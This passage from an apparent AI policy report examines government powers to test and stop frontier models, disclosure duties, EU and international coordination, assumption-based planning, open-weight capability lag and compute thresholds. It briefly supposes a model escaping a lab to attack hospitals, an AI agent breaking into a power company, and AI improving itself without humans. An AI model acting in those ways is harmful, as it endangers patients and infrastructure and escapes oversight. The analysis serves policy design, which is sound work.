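| Settle a dispute between agencies | The AI Cabinet Committee | The Super Intelligence Force, while it exists |

Britain has a clearer way to coordinate its departments, because the prime minister can settle disputes between them. The United States has more power over developers, as the administration showed when it put export controls on two Anthropic models. But export controls are poorly suited to this event, because they wouldn't necessarily keep the model from people inside the United States who attack American hospitals.

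Neither government sets a firm deadline for the developer. The American demand for immediate disclosure comes closest, but it applies to incidents, and a company could argue that a successful test in a sealed laboratory is not an incident. If the model escaped and attacked a real hospital, officials in both countries could apply more laws, but patients might already have been harmed by then.

The developer might well behave responsibly. Companies told the British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but this developer might conclude that its safeguards will stop customers from using the dangerous skill. If it called the institute on 11 January, five evaluators could complete 15 staff-weeks of testing by the launch, half of what a full test needed in the earlier example. The evaluators could ask for three more weeks to finish, but the developer could refuse.

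American states may supply some of the missing powers. On 18 November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations to require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and to let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are proposals, but California has already passed laws to create a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors. If legislators also adopted the recommendations, a California official might have clearer power than any other official to stop a dangerous American model.

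The British committee's proposed regulator would also fill most of the empty places in the table. It could require independent verification and delay the launch. Parliament would still have to set time limits and decide what happens if the regulator misses one. For example, if an understaffed regulator has ten working days to object, it will let dangerous models through if silence counts as consent and hold up harmless ones if silence counts as refusal. Refusal is the better default for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can reverse the release. Consent may be adequate for a small update to an online service that the company can switch off.

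### One central body or several specialists

A central body makes it easier to say who is responsible. The developer in the example would have one office to contact, and an official there could weigh the risk to hospitals against other concerns. Concentrating the work also makes sense when few people can test frontier models. If five agencies each hired two experts, none might have enough people for a full test.

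But a central team can't know every industry. Its cyber experts may understand the attack but not know which hospitals could disconnect their records for a day without endangering patients. It may also favour the risks its leaders know best. An intelligence chief chairs the American task force, and TechTarget argues that policymakers already respond faster to cyber and national security threats than to problems such as job losses and concentration of power.

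A powerful central regulator could also do harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to prepare for AI that automates AI research without creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. A regulator that can block any model could delay a small firm's product to protect a large one, or threaten a company whose chief executive has criticised the president. This danger is a reason to limit the regulator's powers to defined risks, require it to publish its reasons and allow quick appeals. It is a weaker argument against any power to stop a release, because informal pressure can also be abused and is harder to challenge in court.

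The best way to divide responsibility is by the stage of a model's life. One central body should oversee frontier models before release, when their possible uses are too varied for any sector regulator. Specialist agencies should oversee their use in hospitals, banks and power stations, and the central body should have to pass on any finding that affects those agencies. Most AI systems would then be regulated at the point of use, as Britain prefers, with an exception for the few models that are dangerous even before they reach customers.

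### Asking developers or compelling them

Voluntary access has worked better in Britain than its critics expected. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 the institute could not get some developers' models for testing before release, despite the agreement at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. Frustrated MPs wanted the next government to name the companies that refused, according to Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*. By May 2026 a minister had told the Commons that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos, according to Westminster Brief.

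"Engaged with" could mean a full test or a short conversation, so the claim is weaker than it sounds. The improvement is still evidence that developers will cooperate without a law. They may also be more candid with an institute that can't punish them. That is a good reason to keep the testers separate from the regulator, as the business committee proposes.

Voluntary arrangements are weakest in the rare case where a company has most to lose by cooperating. Suppose developers make ten dangerous discoveries a year and report each with a probability of 95 per cent. If the decisions are independent, the chance that they report all ten is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). A legal duty that raised the probability of reporting each discovery to 99 per cent would raise the chance that they report all ten to about 90 per cent.

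Requiring developers to report dangers can also backfire. If every discovery leads to a delay, they have a reason to avoid looking closely. In the same example, suppose the new duty made them test less and find only seven of the ten dangers. The government would hear about 6.9 on average, compared with 9.5 under the voluntary system. A duty to report therefore needs a duty to test, and independent evaluators who can check whether the company tested properly.

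Legal protection can encourage disclosure without requiring it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some defensive monitoring by American companies that surveillance law might otherwise forbid, and supports sharing threat information with the government. At its November meeting, the Super Intelligence Force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Act was due to expire in December, so companies could lose a reason to share information before the government had finished designing a new reporting system.

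## Plans that depend on several countries

An AI model built in Britain or China can break into a hospital's computers in the other country, but nobody can settle a dispute between the two countries the way a British prime minister can settle one between two ministries. Governments therefore make joint plans, which are harder to judge than national ones.

A national plan usually has a finance ministry to pay for it, an auditor who can ask for records and a legislature that can compel people to act. A plan shared between governments often has none of these. Suppose ten countries promise to train 500 model evaluators together by 2029 and train only 300. If the plan assigned each country 50, an outsider could name those that fell short. Without individual targets, every government could claim to have done its part and blame the others. The countries might also count differently. For example,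 one might include anyone who took a two-day course.

### The European Union's Coordinated Plan

The EU should be the easiest place to judge a shared plan, because it has a common budget and its own auditor. In December 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted a Coordinated Plan on AI with 43 measures for itself and 17 for member states. It adopted a second version in 2021. The plan's overall goal included "ethical and secure AI", but it dealt mostly with investment and research. The EU can only coordinate or support what its members do in these fields, so the plan placed no binding obligations on them.

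The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) examines how well the European Commission carried out its part of the EU's AI plan. The auditors read internal and public documents, interviewed officials and surveyed 27 national authorities, of which 20 replied. They reviewed ten finished research projects and visited the funding recipients for four of them. They judged the plan against the Commission's own guidelines, which call for specific and measurable objectives, and compared it with American and British plans. They also discussed benchmarks with staff from the US Government Accountability Office.

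The plan's main target was for public and private investment in AI to total €20 billion over 2018–2020, then reach €20 billion a year over the following decade. The plan set no targets for what the money should achieve. The auditors found no documented assessment to justify the figures and no explanation of how to measure them. Investment beat the first target, but the investment gap between the EU and the United States more than doubled over the same three years. The Commission still left the target unchanged in 2021, so the EU could meet it every year and fall further behind, even though the plan was meant to help it compete.

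The plan called for annual monitoring reviews, but the Commission produced only one internal report, in 2022. That report covered some of the Commission's own actions and none of its recommendations to member states. It was still useful because it revealed several delays.

The auditors were most critical of coordination with member states. By the deadline of June 2019, only ten members had published national AI strategies, and five had done so before the EU plan existed, so the plan could have prompted at most five. Four countries still had no strategy in mid-2023. Only nine of the 20 authorities that answered the survey had set multi-year targets for public spending on AI. The Commission had no framework for matching national plans to the EU's, although it has one for climate policy, and it couldn't work out how much each country was contributing to the €20 billion.

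The plan's ethics guidelines had a similar weakness. They were not binding, and no institution ensured that countries applied them consistently. The auditors concluded that there was no assurance that the 2018 plan had succeeded in promoting trustworthy AI.

The European Court of Auditors asked the Commission to agree national investment targets with member states by the end of 2024, and to justify the EU's targets and monitor progress regularly from 2025. The European Commission (2024) welcomed the audit. In November 2024, finance ministers responded in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024). They agreed that research projects needed measurable targets and indicators, but didn't want these to burden recipients or member states. That reservation matters because member states hold much of the data the Commission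 lacked.

EU law has changed more than the Coordinated Plan has. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and, unlike the plan, creates binding duties, including some for developers of frontier models. Shamir and Khullar (2025) note in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the EU has also dropped a proposal for common rules on who pays when AI causes damage. They cite the EU's newer AI Continent Action Plan as part of a wider shift from shared safety frameworks towards competition and growth. A new plan addresses the auditors' complaint only if it gives each member state its own figure.

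### The network of safety institutes

Governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the founding statement defined no specific goals or mechanisms. The statement only listed activities that cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research and exchanging tests, so a member could do none of them without breaking its word.

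The network's most concrete work has been joint testing. For its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, several institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered AI agents. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year.

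The network of institutes can give governments a common way to measure AI systems, though it can't make a developer hand over a model or make a member publish a result. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, a set of voluntary guidelines for AI companies, calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems but, as CSIS notes, lacks technical definitions of either word. If the institutes agreed on a test of robustness, a cautious government and a relaxed one could set different limits on the same scale, and an outsider could compare them.

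Members also bring very different resources. The American institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. Most frontier developers are American, so the institute closest to them has the smaller budget, and the other members can't require the US government to increase it.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. He had already promised in September to seek a single set of global principles and standards, as Diena.lt's *JK pirmininkaujant G20 bus dirbama prie DI saugumo standartų* reported. The November version has four guardrails:

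- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it

The guardrail on reporting would be the easiest to turn into a measure, because "quick" only needs a time limit. One option is the 24 hours that Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give essential services to report serious attacks, according to 10 Downing Street. Public confidence would be the hardest, because people can overestimate or underestimate how safe a technology is.

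GAO's six characteristics give a rough idea of how much is missing.

| Characteristic | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and methodology | Partially addresses | The aim is to keep humans in control, and a letter from the AI Security Institute prompted it, but nothing defines which models or developers it covers |
| Problem definition and risk assessment | Partially addresses | The letter describes the risk of AI that improves itself, and admits uncertainty, but doesn't show which countries or services are most exposed |
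| Goals and performance measures | Partially addresses | There are four goals and a date for signing, but no measure of whether the guardrails work |
| Resources | Does not address | Britain offers other countries its institute's expertise, without an amount or terms, and nobody else has offered anything |
| Roles and coordination | Partially addresses | The institute drafts standards and developers report incidents, but no body settles disputes or responds to a breach |
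| Integration and implementation | Does not address | Nothing explains how the compact would fit with the network of institutes, the Hiroshima code or the US-China talks |

A more generous assessor could give partial credit for the offer of expertise. Other governments haven't negotiated the proposal yet, so it's early to grade it, and the table is more useful as a list of what they need to add.

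The timetable is a more serious problem. The summit is on 27–28 November 2027, almost a year after the announcement. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that AI capable of improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit to act, according to The Straits Times, and IBTimes UK reports that he wants international work to start at once. But the announcement has no dated step between the standards, which are due before the Miami meeting in December 2026, and the Manchester summit. Governments could add some without waiting for a final text. For example, by March they could name an official to receive incident reports, and by June they could run a joint test.

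Britain also needs the agreement of the United States, since the G20 works by consensus. Trump opposed global rules on AI at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He may still accept practical cooperation, since in September Burnham announced a partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure from attack. The most likely compromise is a text that omits anything resembling a rule.

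*The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, none of which uses the language of rivalry in connection with AI. Turobov takes this as evidence that the G20 has deliberately kept AI apart from its members' other conflicts. But every member has to accept these documents, so the wording would probably be friendly even if the governments were competing fiercely. The G20's 2019 AI principles were explicitly non-binding.

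### The US-China dialogue

In late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to establish a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Officials had already held a first session that month during trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on UDN, a Taiwanese news site.

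Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation, but neither side announced a breakthrough and the White House had not yet published its own account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The leaders' meeting was separate from the dialogue between the two governments. UDN reports that they set the next round of that dialogue for 27 November. Because a scheduled round may not take place, an assessor should count only the September session until an account from either government confirms a second.

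Even the deadline for that second round is unclear. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The Chinese text puts the next exchange "in November 2026" and the American one "by November 2026". The American wording could mean before the month begins, so a meeting on 27 November would arguably be late under that text. UDN gives the deadline as the end of the year.

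The US and China were still establishing the incident channel in November, according to a speech by Bessent reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP that the channel's value depends on whether the text defines an "incident" and who is at each end, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

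Both governments also need to hear about incidents before they can pass on a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that each would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. The US government is still studying whether to require companies to report. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese power company on a Monday and the developer tells nobody until Friday. Chinese engineers could find the intrusion on Tuesday and suspect an attack by the US government, while the American official responsible for the channel would not know about it.

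The channel could still calm such a crisis, because the American official could at least deny that the government had ordered an attack. But the wider relationship may limit what the two sides build. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts warn new American curbs on AI chips will test the détente. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

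### Judging a promise that nobody can enforce

Sceptics argue that an outsider can't judge an agreement of this kind, because a government can't fail to meet obligations it doesn't have, and one that dislikes its score can stop supplying the data. The EU's experience gives this argument some support. The Commission's research centre published three comparisons of national AI strategies between 2020 and 2022, and then the Commission discontinued them. The same could happen more easily in a network that rests on a statement of intent, without the EU's treaties, courts and common budget.

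But the same case is the best evidence against the sceptics. The Coordinated Plan placed no obligations on member states, yet the auditors could still show that most of them had missed the deadline for national strategies. They could do this because the plan set a date and anyone can check whether a country has published a strategy. They couldn't do the same for the investment target, because the plan didn't divide it among member states. Outsiders need a definite promise and access to evidence, and without those a treaty would be no easier to judge than a voluntary plan.

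Shared tests could provide both. Suppose the network's ten members each agree to run the same cyber test on the same 12 models and publish every result within 30 days. That should produce 120 results. If only 90 appear, the members have kept 75 per cent of their promise, and anyone can see which institutes' results are missing. Comparing the results would also help expose careless testing. If nine institutes find that a model can break into a test network and the tenth finds that it can't, the tenth would need to explain why its result differs.

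The members would still choose which models to test, and could avoid the ones most likely to embarrass a national champion. Company reports published under the Hiroshima code have a similar limit unless someone independent can check them, because the companies decide what to disclose.

Rival governments will probably disclose less about how their agreements are working, since neither wants to publish its weaknesses. The US and China could still let outsiders partly assess the channel between them, without disclosing any incidents, by sending each other a test message every month and publishing how many were answered within an hour. Two answers out of 12 would show that the channel didn't work, though even 11 wouldn't prove that either side would be honest in a crisis.

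## Planning assumptions and how to find them

The US-China incident channel can carry a warning only if a developer first tells its own government what happened. Nobody knows whether developers would do that in a crisis, so the channel depends on a planning assumption, which is something that must be true for a plan to work. Plans often leave such assumptions unstated. For example, most of the Defense Department documents that GAO graded in 2022 didn't discuss the external factors they depended on. An assessor therefore usually has to work out a plan's assumptions from the actions it proposes.

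### Goals, forecasts and facts

A planning assumption is a forecast that a plan relies on. For example, an analyst might forecast that by next summer criminals will be able to download a model as good at hacking as today's best. That forecast becomes a planning assumption if the health ministry schedules its software repairs to finish in the spring because it expects to have until the summer. A goal, by contrast, describes what a government wants, such as hospitals that repair critical software flaws within seven days.

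Facts are hard to separate from assumptions. American military doctrine, quoted in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011), defines a fact as information known to be true, such as the verified location of troops. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a guide that the research organisation RAND wrote for the US Army, treats "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as a judgement, because analysts can measure the number only indirectly. AI policy has many judgements like this that sound like facts. For example, the figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 is an estimate that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, worked out from the hardware and the length of the training run.

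Dewar and colleagues deliberately define an assumption without regard to whether it is true. Officials using this definition therefore have to list even the claims they feel sure of, which are often the ones nobody has checked for years.

### How assumption-based planning works

RAND developed assumption-based planning because the Army's long-range planners had been extending current trends into a single likely future. That is reasonable in stable times, but after the Cold War no single future looked very likely. Planners using the method start from an existing plan and look for what could make it fail. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the five steps using a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio.

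| Step | What planners do | The dinner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assumptions | List what the plan takes for granted | The guest is free, the patio has a table, the evening is warm and the car works |
| 2. Weak points | Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable | The guest's availability, if this is a first date |
| 3. Signposts | Choose warning signs to watch for | A forecast of rain that evening |
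| 4. Shaping actions | Act to keep an assumption true | Book the table and have the car repaired |
| 5. Hedging actions | Prepare for an assumption to fail | Ask a neighbour whether you could borrow a car |

An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would require the plan to change. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail during the period the plan covers. Planners can ignore most assumptions that have only one of these properties. For example, a birthday dinner for a spouse depends on the spouse being free, but that assumption is unlikely to fail.

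An assumption can be important in general without being load-bearing for the plan. The Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside allied forces, but the RAND researchers did not count allied support as load-bearing, because the Army would operate in much the same way if it had to fight alone. They did count the effectiveness of American long-range weapons, because the Army's concept for future battles made little sense without it.

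The researchers found 23 assumptions in that concept, 15 stated by the Army and eight unstated. Among the examples they published, only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing. To find such assumptions, they recommend looking for sentences that record a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is a good candidate, because an army that prefers attack to defence must believe something about its enemies. A promise to produce the best soldiers is less useful, because any army would make it.

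Some assumptions stay hidden because they are awkward to discuss. The Army's concept assumed that there would still be a separate army in 15 years. An AI safety institute's plan may likewise assume that the institute will survive the next election.

There is little evidence that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing can prove this in the short term, and they judge the method by whether planners find it useful, although planners can like a method that doesn't help them. Dewar's examples include a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the economic boom would continue. The exercise exposed this assumption, but the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. An outside assessor needs less from the method than a planner does, because the assessor only has to find out what the plan depends on. Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues have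 already applied the method to national strategies in *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*.

### The five steps on one sentence

America's AI Action Plan recommends that CAISI, the federal testing centre, lead evaluations of frontier AI systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. The recommendation states no assumptions, but the words "in partnership" imply one. The White House could have asked Congress to make testing compulsory, so it must have expected developers to keep cooperating voluntarily. The recommendation also rests on the assumptions that the most dangerous systems will come from companies willing to work with CAISI, that tests can find the dangers, and that somebody will act on the results.

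The second step is to imagine each assumption failing by the end of 2028. If other developers displaced today's leaders, CAISI could sign new agreements with them, so the plan doesn't depend on which developers lead. It needs somebody to still be building frontier models, but that is hardly in doubt for the next two years. Developers' continued cooperation is both load-bearing and vulnerable, because CAISI can't test an unreleased model that a developer withholds, and a developer might withhold one if it were racing a rival to launch or in a dispute with the White House.

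A signpost has to be unambiguous and hard to fake. A developer's statement that it "works closely with CAISI" is a poor signpost, because the company could keep saying so after it stopped sharing models. A better one is the number of working days between when CAISI receives a model and when the developer releases it. Officials could treat the assumption as doubtful if the median falls below 20 days, or if a leading developer releases a model that CAISI has never seen. Outsiders could track this signpost too if CAISI published the dates.

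To keep developers cooperating, CAISI could protect their trade secrets and share intelligence about attackers with them. Congress could also make access compulsory, which would secure it more firmly but would replace the plan's partnership with developers.

To plan hedges, RAND suggests imagining a realistic world in which the assumption has already failed. For example, it might be March 2028, and the largest developer has ended its agreement a week before releasing a model that can break into hospital networks. Officials would want a bill already drafted, evaluators who could test the model with only a customer's access, and hospitals that could keep treating patients while their networks were down. The government would have to start on all of this well before 2028.

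The recommendation doesn't include any signposts or hedges. An outsider therefore can't tell what would convince officials that voluntary testing had stopped working.

### Assumptions common in AI plans

The same few assumptions support many AI plans. The thresholds in this table are illustrative, and a government would have to choose its own.

| Assumption | Why plans need it | Possible signpost |
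|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal dangerous abilities before release | Developers can repair only the faults they know about | Within 90 days of a release, outside researchers find a dangerous ability that official tests missed |
| Few companies hold those abilities | Agreements with a handful of developers then cover most of the danger | More than ten developers have a model that passes the institute's hardest hacking tests |
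| Companies keep granting access | Most institutes can't compel them | A leading developer releases a model after giving the institute fewer than 20 working days |
| Openly released models lag by a known interval | The lag gives hospitals, banks and others time to prepare | An open model matches a closed one released less than four months earlier |
| Training compute tracks risk | Some laws apply extra duties only above a compute threshold | A model below the threshold does as well on cyber or biology tests as one above it |

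The first assumption is the hardest to monitor, because a test that misses a dangerous ability gives the same result as a test of a safe model. AISI has warned that tests run on small budgets can understate what models can do, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

The assumption that only a few companies hold dangerous abilities is already weakening. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities in benign hands, which goes a little too far. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model anyone can download, was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but was still significantly less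 capable than the strongest closed American models. For now, only a few companies have the most advanced abilities, though others soon match each one.

A plan's coverage can also fall behind such a change. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly did not yet cover open ones. Leaving out open models makes sense only while they are too weak to pose much cyber risk.

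### How far openly released models lag

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't switch it off. Defenders' time to prepare is therefore the gap between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one with the same abilities.

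Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes a separate estimate for hacking. Britain's AISI uses its own hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Measured by | Skills | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | An earlier estimate | 3 months on average |
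| Epoch AI | General | From January 2026, published in May | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, tested in 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, published in October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a steady trend, partly because the tests differ. Even AISI's own tests produced different results for GLM-5.2. On short tasks that each need one skill, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what a criminal would do.

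The true lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. But AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

A plan that depends on one exact figure is therefore fragile. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A health ministry that began an eight-month repair programme that month would have finished in December. If open models lagged closed ones by ten months, they would catch up in February 2027, two months after the repairs ended. With a seven-month lag they would catch up in November, before the repairs were complete, and with a four-month lag in August.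 AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the April jumps. The ministry should plan for the short end of the range and use test results from an actual open model as its signpost.

### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computation in training to decide which models are dangerous enough to deserve extra rules. It counts this in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The law then treats it as a systemic risk, and its developer must do more, such as assess and reduce the risks.

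President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and required developers above it to report to the federal government. By Epoch's estimates, the first publicly known model to cross that threshold was xAI's Grok-3. It came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump rescinded the order.

The EU's lawmakers were unusually open about their assumption. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the threshold as an initial one. This reasoning assumes that more compute means more capability and that more capability means more risk.

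There is good evidence that compute is linked to capability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls compute a useful proxy because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. But Epoch AI's estimates also show that the relationship has shifted as developers have learned to train models more efficiently.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Capabilities Index | Above the EU line |
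|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | No |

Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, used just over a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher. It scored about the same as Grok 4, which used roughly 86 times as much compute. Epoch labels its Grok 4 figure speculative, but even if that figure were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have used almost nine times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5's total under EU rules could be higher than Epoch's figure, because the EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

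A signpost for this assumption would have given an early warning. In May 2025, DeepSeek released a version of R1 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 142, well above GPT-4. The EU's rules for general-purpose models were not due to become enforceable until August 2026, more than a year later.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI made a similar gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) finds that GPT-5 was likely the first of the company's main models to use less training compute than its predecessor. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of data, then refine it for particular skills in post-training. Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

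Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to use post-training to improve a model's reasoning. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training by roughly a factor of ten without losing performance. For instance, a model that once needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and a hundredth as much post-training could match its old performance with about 5.5 × 10²⁴ in total, which would take it below the EU's line. Epoch stresses that the factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data.

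The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because it ran so many experiments first. Epoch also expected the company's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, since post-training couldn't keep growing so fast without becoming a large part of the budget. The link between compute and capability is therefore weaker than it was, but it may still hold. A threshold on training compute also doesn't count the compute a model uses when it runs, which can make the same model much more capable.

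### Changing the number

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and 22 more that it couldn't rule out. They came from 12 developers and included GPT-4, Claude Opus 4, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco and three video generators. Models trained with similar amounts of compute can therefore pose very different risks. A video generator can't plan a cyberattack, though it may carry risks of its own.

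The European Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation called a delegated act, without reopening the AI Act. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports revising it. But by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, and observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

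Raising the line to 10²⁶ would shorten the list for only a few years. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Those figures may be too high, since Epoch later found that the compute behind the best models had grown more slowly than expected. A higher line would also miss more of the capable models. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 would both have been below it. Lowering the line would catch Kimi K2.5 but also add many weaker models, so no single number can fix both problems.

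### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of the threshold can argue that compute is an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, even if it doesn't measure risk accurately. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that under the AI Act, developers should know before they finish a model whether it will cross the threshold, because a large training run takes so much planning. A regulator can't test a model's hacking skills until the model exists, but it can ask about compute months earlier. The threshold also saves a lot of work. In 2025 Epoch counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³ operations, about ten times as many as it had found above the EU's threshold.

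The defence holds if most dangerous models are above the threshold and the regulator has another way to find the rest. In an invented example, developers release 300 models a year, ten of them dangerous, and 30 models are above the threshold, including nine of the dangerous ones. A regulator that can test 35 models will find those nine and have five tests left to look for the tenth.

If training then becomes so efficient that only five of the ten dangerous models are above the line, the regulator will find only those five in its 30 tests. If it tested five more models, chosen at random from the other 270, it would have less than a one-in-ten chance of finding a dangerous one (5 × 5/270 ≈ 0.09). It would do far better to test the five with the highest benchmark scores.

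EU law also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. This works only if somebody notices the model in time.

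The Commission's priorities for 2026 are therefore worrying. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority but ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower. A new threshold could cover fewer harmless models, but the Commission would need good criteria to catch a dangerous model below it.

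## How quickly growing capability makes an assumption false

Some planning assumptions fail suddenly, as when a developer quarrels with a government and stops sharing its models, while others fail gradually as models improve. If a capability grows at a fairly steady rate, an assessor can estimate when it will make an assumption false and whether the government can change its plan before then.

### The argument in three premises

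Suppose a health ministry publishes a two-year plan in January 2027, when the best model available to criminals can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert one hour (all figures here are invented). The ministry's engineers estimate that hacking a typical hospital would take an expert four hours, so the plan assumes that criminals can't do it with AI alone. That assumption fails once criminals have access to a model that can complete four-hour tasks.

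The general argument has three premises:

1. A capability doubles every *d* months.
2. An assumption stays true until that capability has grown by a factor of *m*. For the hospitals, *m* is 4.
3. The government has a revision lag of *L* months, the time from evidence that its plan is out of date to a changed plan in force.

After *t* months the capability has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). The assumption fails when this factor reaches *m*, after *d* × log₂(*m*) months. Here log₂(*m*) is the number of doublings needed to reach *m*, so it is two when *m* is 4 and three when *m* is 8. If *L* is longer than *d* × log₂(*m*), the plan will rest on a false assumption for a while even if officials start revising it on the day they publish it. If they don't start until the assumption fails, the plan will rest on a false assumption for the whole of *L*.

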